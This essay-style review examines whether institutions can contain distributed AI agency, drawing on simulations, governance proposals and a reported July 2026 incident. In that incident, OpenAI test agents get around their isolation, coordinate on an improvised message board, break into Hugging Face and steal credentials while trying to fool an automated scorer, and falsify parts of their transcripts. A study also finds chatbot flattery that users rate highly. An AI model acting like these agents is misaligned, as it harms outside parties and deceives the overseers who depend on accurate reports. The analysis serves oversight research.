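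Eleven of 40 groups avoided starvation when they began with 100 units in a common treasury, and ten of them kept all five members by sharing out the reserve. Eleven groups also succeeded when the agents had more time to reason, but all of them did so by reducing their membership. Rehm counts both results as successes because nobody starved, so the identical survival rates don't show whether groups kept all their members.

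The lake scenario has, on a small scale, a problem that any agreement to slow down AI would face. A rule is hard to pass when voters can see that they will lose by it, and easier when there is something to compensate them with. Human voters may behave differently from the agents, whose choices were very sensitive to wording. The agents' willingness to remove themselves could rise from 2.5 to 91 per cent because of a single sentence.

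### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents did serious harm outside a simulation when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as a technical report by OpenAI.

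OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that should have isolated it from the internet and from the other agents. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires.

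Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages in an internal system that OpenAI provided for a different purpose. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR inferred that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

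The agents joined the attack although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* mentions one agent that refused, and a commenter wanted its name published so that people could honour it.

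Some of this fits Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process. One agent coordinated much of the early work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. As it did less, others did more, and a different agent became an important coordinator of the attack. However, the process was less robust than Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the central coordinators METR had identified, stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not discover. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, though a lack of useful results probably contributed.

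One company ran all the agents in the incident, so it did not test competition between firms. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. They also served their owner poorly, going to great lengths to get around instructions that allowed only one way of attacking the target. Christiano would probably call that a failure of single-single alignment, which became more dangerous because hundreds of agents shared it and could cooperate.

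It also counts against Drexler's argument that an agent with a limited task has no use for extra resources. The argument holds for a translation program that can finish its page. But an agent that can't finish by permitted means, and gets credit only for finishing, has a use for passwords, internet access and help from other agents, even though its task is just as limited.

### How people found out

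People had several earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI reports that agents in training were leaving one another messages by mid-May, and that an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the same internal system, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. When the system failed on 4 July, responders took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, but they did not understand how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate.

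Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI still didn't know its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led to a new investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own inquiry. OpenAI then stopped the test. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model, some weeks before the wider pauses in the industry.

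People contained the attack, but Hugging Face, the victim, stopped it before OpenAI, which owned the agents, had recognised it. This gives some support to the view that people can push back at many points in a network, since Hugging Face had its own security staff and its own reasons to look. The weakest point was inside OpenAI, where an alarm worked in June but people decided to let the test continue.

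The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company set the scope of their inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. To examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and could have misled them. They found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In Christiano's 2021 story, machines end up controlling the evidence about their own behaviour. The falsification METR found was much more limited and consisted of obvious tests of the method, though METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

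### What users hand over to a chatbot

A person can also lose control in a conversation that seems helpful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

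The researchers looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, how they judged right and wrong, or what they did. One AI model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remainder on a scale from none to severe. For example:

- **Beliefs:** failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe.
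- **Value judgements:** occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question was mild, while trusting only its ethical guidance was severe.
- **Actions:** asking whether to send a message now was mild, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life was severe.

The researchers distinguished the potential for distortion from signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

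| | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The second column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a fraction of the first. The true figures could be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

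The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, the most common use.

The researchers checked the ratings against human ones, and over 95 per cent were within one level. This is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, and it doesn't establish how many of the few severe cases a person would also have rated severe.

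Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. This is a small, direct example of what Kulveit and colleagues claim, that economies and cultures already reward some things that harm people. A company that trained its assistant to earn good ratings could unintentionally make it more flattering and more controlling. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

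These figures can't show a loss of institutional power. In the study, disempowerment depends on whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. A translator who loses her job to AI and understands what happened doesn't count as disempowered, but a civil servant with a secure job and a vote does if Claude has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him. Researchers can't tell from a conversation whether an employer still needs the user's work, whether a court would protect her property, or whether her vote has any effect. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, so they could not see whether one person's dependence grew over time.

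These observations suggest how the two kinds of loss might be connected. Before AI replaces workers, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users produce more but their work no longer reflects what they value, institutions could start to drift from those values while humans still hold all the jobs.

### Wages and delegated decisions

Labour's share of income is closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. In the United States, it was about 54 per cent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, according to official figures, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the recent fall happened too early to confirm gradual disempowerment. The share dropped from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent by the early 2010s, roughly ten years before ChatGPT. Economists have attributed that drop to imports, the market power of large companies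 and older kinds of automation, among other causes. The figure also doesn't show who receives the rest of the income.

Evidence on how many decisions companies have handed to AI is much weaker. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 40 per cent of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in 2025. The forecast is about software features, so it counts an agent that drafts an email for a clerk to approve the same as one that spends the company's money unsupervised. Critch's argument depends on what a firm loses by keeping a person to approve decisions, which neither example shows.

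### Telling lost influence from ordinary automation

Statistics on wages and AI use can miss a loss of human influence. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals replace the staff who plan nurses' shifts with the same program and save the same amount of money, so their figures for wages and AI use are identical. At the first, nurses complain about consecutive night shifts, and a manager changes the program's settings within a week. At the second, people have lost influence because managers have no authority to change the settings and nobody remembers how to plan shifts by hand.

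Several measurements could tell the hospitals apart, and most would work for a company or a government department too.

| Measurement | Ordinary automation | Lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch | Stays high | Falls towards zero |
| Time and cost of running the service without AI for a week | Stay manageable | Rise until nobody can do it |
| Change in decisions when the people affected object | As large as before | Shrinks, though objections are as strong |
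| Cost to the institution when workers or customers withdraw | May fall, but people have other ways to apply pressure | Falls, and nothing replaces it |
| Profit a firm gives up by keeping human approval | Small, or shrinking as AI improves | Growing as AI improves |
| Share of output that goes to households or to services voters choose | Steady | Falling |

No single measurement is enough to show that people have lost influence. Automatic lifts, for example, ended the bargaining power of lift operators, but the operators kept their votes and could find other work. The strongest evidence would be a decline on most of these measures at once, in several institutions, including those that people would normally use to correct the others.

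The hospitals could detect a decline only by comparing against an earlier figure, so they would have to record how they respond to complaints before they install the program. They would also have to practise planning shifts by hand while some of the old planners are still there to help.

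## If agency is distributed, does it follow that institutions can contain AI?

In the hospital example, one set of managers stayed in charge and the other was helpless, though both used the same program. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the effects of AI in general depend on the people and organisations that use it, so those users have many chances to stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades.

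Narayanan and Kapoor base their view that human institutions can contain AI on empirical claims about how fast organisations adopt technology, why companies take care and what regulators have achieved before. Any of these claims could turn out to be false. They don't infer their view simply from the premise that AI's power lies in a network that includes human institutions.

### Why power might lag behind ability

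Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, or its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep increasing. But an AI system that could run a bank has no power over a bank until the bank gives it accounts, passwords and authority. People who worry about a takeover usually assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the systems from acquiring so much power.

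Before a new AI method affects society, somebody has to build a product with it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws often have to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call this a long causal chain with many points where people can intervene. A tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the chain can be slow. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

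Even when a technology works, organisations may need years to benefit from it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between access to AI and serious use of it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. According to the later guide, almost a year after "thinking" models appeared, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Both figures are old for this field, and companies have since begun selling agents that work for hours at a time. The figures still show why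 the number of users is a poor measure of how much work people have handed over to AI.

Slow adoption would also give people time to find cheaper ways of controlling AI. Like Critch, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a company has a person approve every decision, either the approval will become a formality or the company will lose business to a less careful rival. But they think a company can keep control without such approval by auditing the system regularly, limiting its access to what the job requires, making its actions reversible, and having it stop automatically when something unusual happens. In terms of the earlier growth calculation, they expect supervision to cost a small share of a company's returns.

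They also predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. If they are right, the argument for gradual disempowerment becomes much weaker, because institutions will still need people. Supervisors who can stop the machines by striking have as much bargaining power as the bus drivers in the earlier example, but they would lose it if the machines could run just as well without them.

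### When caution pays

Narayanan and Kapoor think markets often reward safety, with self-driving cars as their main example. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and investigations when they wrote. The example counts against the idea that the least careful competitor always wins, though four companies are a small sample and many things besides safety affect whether a company succeeds.

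Where markets don't reward caution, regulation can make careless companies bear the costs. Early American meatpackers and mine owners cut corners until inspection and liability made dangerous practices more expensive. The inspector in the two-firm game is the same remedy, and governments have managed to apply it many times.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument that institutions can contain AI. After a plane crash, investigators can usually find out what failed, and the airline's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager becomes depressed, it is hard to establish how much a recommendation algorithm contributed, and researchers still disagree about the general effect. Companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendations, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble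 social media.

A gradual loss of influence looks much more like the social media case. There would be no crash when a government stopped needing its citizens' taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard rising inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy as extremely serious risks, but think they are unlikely to be existential. They offer little argument for this second view, so their essay is a stronger reply to the Production Web than to Kulveit and colleagues.

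They also limit the argument by leaving out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, and by not trying to predict what happens after the world they describe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. They still doubt that self-improvement would be enough for a takeover, since a better-designed system would still need permission to run a hospital, for example.

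In *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong critic objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct, since water warms gradually and then boils. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't need the comparison if the obstacles they describe exist, because even an unprecedented technology would have to go through processes such as hospital procurement. The critic thinks some of their policy conclusions may be right anyway, and wants the United States and its allies to keep control of the technology's direction. If rivals also sought that control, they would be harder to bring into an agreement.

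### Attackers need no adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He cited average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent as signs that AI was so far behaving like other technologies. But he thought AI was creating dangers, such as cyberattacks, that called for extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They acknowledged that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational change. A hospital may take five years to introduce a new system, but a criminal can attack the hospital immediately. Their case on misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb harm and recover from it, which they call resilience.

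Kapoor and Narayanan see some reason for hope in software security. Programs that search for flaws much faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. The transition was still painful. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

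They prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful models, partly because they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They also fear that enforcing such restrictions would require ever wider government powers over research. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. A government with control over all AI research could itself go beyond the limits people accept.

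But resilience needs many decision-makers to work well together. Legislatures have to provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and thousands of hospitals have to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. The optimistic case therefore depends on institutions becoming more competent, and the fact that AI has to work through them doesn't show that they will.

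### What the inference would need

Distributed agency does not guarantee that institutions can contain AI. One coherent case in which many actors share control and institutions still fail is enough to show this. Critch's Production Web is such a case, although it is a hypothetical whose ending he chose. The collapse of the cod stocks off Newfoundland is a real case, though it did not involve AI. Thousands of crews, several fishing companies and more than one government took part, and no single boat could have wiped out the cod. Canada gained control of most of the area in 1977 and had scientists to estimate the stock and officials to set quotas, but both the estimates and the quotas were too high. When the government closed the fishery in 1992, about 30,000 people lost their jobs, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size.

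Many companies and countries also damaged the ozone layer, but in that case governments have largely stopped the damage through an international agreement. Institutions can therefore either succeed or fail when agency is distributed. The cod case shows that success isn't guaranteed, but a single case can't show how often institutions fail, so it can't show that they will probably fail to contain AI.

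To get from distributed agency to containment, an optimist needs at least four further premises:

- Institutions keep some leverage that doesn't depend on AI.
- People correct harm faster than it grows.
- Rivals can make agreements hold.
- Changes stay reversible.

The three accounts bear on these premises differently because Drexler described a system that might work safely, while Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, described possible failures.

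| Premise | AI services | Multipolar failure | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent leverage | Clients make the large decisions, but AI does much of the checking | Lost once automated companies can supply one another | Shrinks as AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers |
| Fast correction | Likely if small failures come first | Fails, because companies outpace boards and courts | Doubtful, because the harm is slow but hard to recognise |
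| Firm agreements | Needed to restrain people who build dangerous agents | Fails, largely by assumption | Needed for any strong limit on AI |
| Reversibility | Good for one service, unclear for a whole economy | Lost once survival depends on the companies | Weakens over time, with no clear point of no return |

The premises can partly make up for one another. A slow response does less damage if people can undo the harm later, and an irreversible change matters less if they stop it early. So if one premise fails, that is a reason to examine the others more closely.

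An institution can use AI and still have leverage of its own. A tax office might use software to find suspicious returns but keep enough inspectors to notice when the software misses an obvious fraud. If it dismissed the inspectors and rented the software from a company it was auditing, it would depend on that company's goodwill. Redistribution doesn't restore this leverage, since it leaves people relying on a government that no longer needs them. The best reason to expect the leverage to last is the prediction that people will keep jobs supervising AI, which researchers can check.

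**Fast correction.** The growth of a harm before people respond depends on two lengths of time. If it doubles every *T* years and the response takes *L* years, it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

Suppose a new law takes three years to pass. A harm that doubles every three years will be twice as large by then. One that doubles every year will be 8 times as large, and one that doubles every three months will be 4,096 times as large, unless there are too few people left for it to affect. Slow adoption helps because it lengthens the doubling time, *T*. Halving a regulator's response time does exactly as much good as doubling *T*.

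But *L* includes the time people take to recognise the harm. A harm that doubles every four years will grow 32-fold if people take twenty years to notice it, whereas one that doubles every year will grow only eightfold if they respond in three. American steamboats are an intermediate case. Their boiler explosions were frequent and obvious, yet Congress passed only a weak inspection law in 1838 and didn't pass a much stricter one until 1852. So a slow technology may still outpace an institution that takes a long time to see the problem or agree on a remedy.

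Narayanan and Kapoor think countries need fewer agreements with each other than people often suppose. A country that lets hospitals use unsafe AI gains little, because most of the victims will be its own patients. They compare this with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power, where fear of local accidents caused a backlash in many countries.

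The comparison works well for accidents, but less well when carelessness brings a country growth or military strength and the harm comes decades later. In that case, rivals would need an agreement with some way to detect and punish violations. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for checks but no legal penalties.

Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology are often slow to give it up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They use the example to explain why organisations will be slow to adopt AI, but it also suggests that an organisation that has rebuilt its work around AI may take just as long to change back.

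### Dafoe on competition and choice

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, and they can point to hospitals, courts and city governments that have shaped how people use AI. Allan Dafoe, who later helped introduce the idea of structural risk, argued in 2015 that such examples don't settle whether determinism is true. He thought that determinists and people who believe society shapes technology can both be right, because they often study events on different scales.

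Someone who studies one factory for two years will see engineers, managers and unions argue about how a machine should work, and that the outcome could have been different. But a comparison of many countries over two centuries may show that those whose choices left them poorer or weaker later copied their rivals or lost ground to them. To explain this pattern, Dafoe proposes that economic and military competition limits the ways technology and society can develop together, a view he calls military–economic adaptationism.

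Suppose a hundred companies freely decide how much human approval to require. Some have boards that care about safety, some have cautious founders, and some have strong unions. Each year the slowest companies go bankrupt, and their replacements copy the fastest. After twenty years, hardly any company requires much approval. A historian of any one company could truthfully report that people shaped its technology, even though competition determined which companies survived.

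Dafoe claims only that technology sometimes determines what societies do. His mechanism depends on competition, so it explains less where competition is weak, and less about a single town or decade than about many countries over a long period. He also treats it as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which allows for mild versions of social shaping. Competition may force every army to adopt railways but leave the colour of the carriages open. Many choices that matter more may also have little effect on wealth or military strength, and societies can still make those freely.

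Japan is an example of both the mechanism and its limits. From the seventeenth century its rulers restricted gun production, though historians dispute how few guns remained. The country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so the policy put it at little disadvantage. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

Governments can also change what competition rewards, as they did by inspecting meatpackers. Dafoe's argument therefore counts much more against leaving containment to separate local decisions than against a rule that applies to all competitors. Such a rule is hardest to establish between rival armies. Military competition is important to Dafoe's explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave that area out.

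### One lever or every lever

A network does give people more places to intervene. Hugging Face could cut off the agents that attacked it without waiting for a regulator or a treaty. A single machine that already controlled its own power supply, money and weapons might give its opponents no such chance.

Whether more points of intervention help depends on how many of them have to work. Suppose ten organisations each have an independent 50 per cent chance of acting on a danger. If any one of them can stop it alone, the chance of success is 99.9 per cent, but if all ten have to act, it is 0.1 per cent.

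Cancelling stolen passwords is close to the first case, because one alert company can do it. Preventing automated companies from moving to a lax country is closer to the second, since one uncooperative country may be enough to attract them. Improving hospitals' defences lies in between, because if half the hospitals repair their software, the attack still hurts patients at the other half.

Jedlička's criticism of models that leave out resistance is a reason for hope in this calculation, since he points to many people who might act. None of the three accounts proves that too few of them will. People can also move a problem from the second case towards the first. For instance, the largest economies could refuse goods from unsafe factories in lax countries.

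### Rules for networks of agents

Some researchers want to design the network so that people can govern it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent could find a company's filings, another could extract the figures, and a third could write code to analyse them, while a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. They credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea, and add that people might do narrow tasks inside such a network while the agents set its objectives.

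A patchwork could arise without anyone planning or noticing it, for example if a better coordinating program connected agents already in use. But Tomašev and colleagues also argue that it might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers could regulate visible transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single system may be impossible to read. Their inference from distributed agency to containment is careful. They accept that containment needs a great deal of deliberate design, and they propose four layers of protection.

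| Layer | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the market | Controlled links to the outside world, automatic halts, deposits that agents lose for misconduct | Whoever runs the market |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to shut it down | Developers and certifiers |
| Monitoring | Hidden warning indicators, searches for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually capable | Independent human overseers with AI tools |
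| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Governments, courts and insurers |

The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, all four together miss only one in 10,000. If every layer relies on copies of the same AI model, they may all miss the same one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that the layers' failures need to be largely uncorrelated.

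Deposits show how much information the market would need. Suppose an agent's owner can gain 1,000 by letting it cheat, and overseers catch 5 per cent of cheats. The owner expects to lose 5 per cent of the deposit, so the deposit must exceed 20,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If overseers caught half of the cheats, anything over 2,000 would be enough. Without good detection, deposits would have to be large, which could keep small companies out. The threat of losing a deposit also works only on owners who can control their agents. In the July attack, the agents made extensive efforts to satisfy an automated scorer, and a fine on OpenAI might not have entered their reasoning.

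Safe agents may also lose business. Tomašev and colleagues expect careful checks to make an agent slower and more expensive, so they suggest safety certificates that would let its owner charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for governing economies of agents, likewise requires that certification not disadvantage companies that comply. It also identifies a gap between checking each agent and checking the whole system. That gap mattered in 2010, when trading programs produced a crash while following their instructions. Customers will pay for a certificate that protects them, but they have less reason to pay for one that mainly protects strangers.

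The most demanding part of the plan is insulating the agents' market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with guarded channels between them. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents are economically useful because they can affect the real world, so every useful channel could also let harm through. Human reviewers might check what passes through, but the agents could overwhelm or manipulate them.

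Companies are not building such a market by default. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of agents by whether people designed them and by how easily things pass in and out. The default is an unplanned economy with no barriers, in which AI agents take part in the human economy. A company that moved its agents behind a barrier while its competitors kept theirs outside would again face the cautious firm's problem, so the plan probably needs a law or an agreement among the largest companies.

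The proposal also needs a central authority to register agents, trace them to their owners, freeze deposits and halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might capture that authority and use it against others. They want the governors to be accountable and incorruptible but don't explain how to make them so. Several competing authorities would be harder to capture all at once, but an agent's owner could then choose the most lenient one.

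Lewis Hammond and colleagues take a broader view in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research. They describe agents that fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, agents that fight because their goals conflict, and agents that cooperate against everyone else, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, giving them traceable identities and settling who is liable for harm that several of them cause together. Developers would have to run the tests, and governments would have to enforce the liability. The report mainly maps the dangers and sets a research agenda, and it leaves much of the detailed design of its recommendations to others.

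Nobody has tested either set of proposals as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment and say many of their measures still need development. The market simulations support the use of penalties, though the simulated regulators could see far more than real ones would. The July attack is less encouraging about insulation and monitoring, because OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed and its staff misread the early warnings.

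A useful trial could start with a small market for low-risk work, such as booking meeting rooms, and give the overseers only the information a real regulator could get. Some participants should be free to mislead the overseers, lobby for weaker rules or take their agents elsewhere. The trial should also include an unannounced order to stop every agent, and record how long people take to obey it and how much of the work they can still do by hand.
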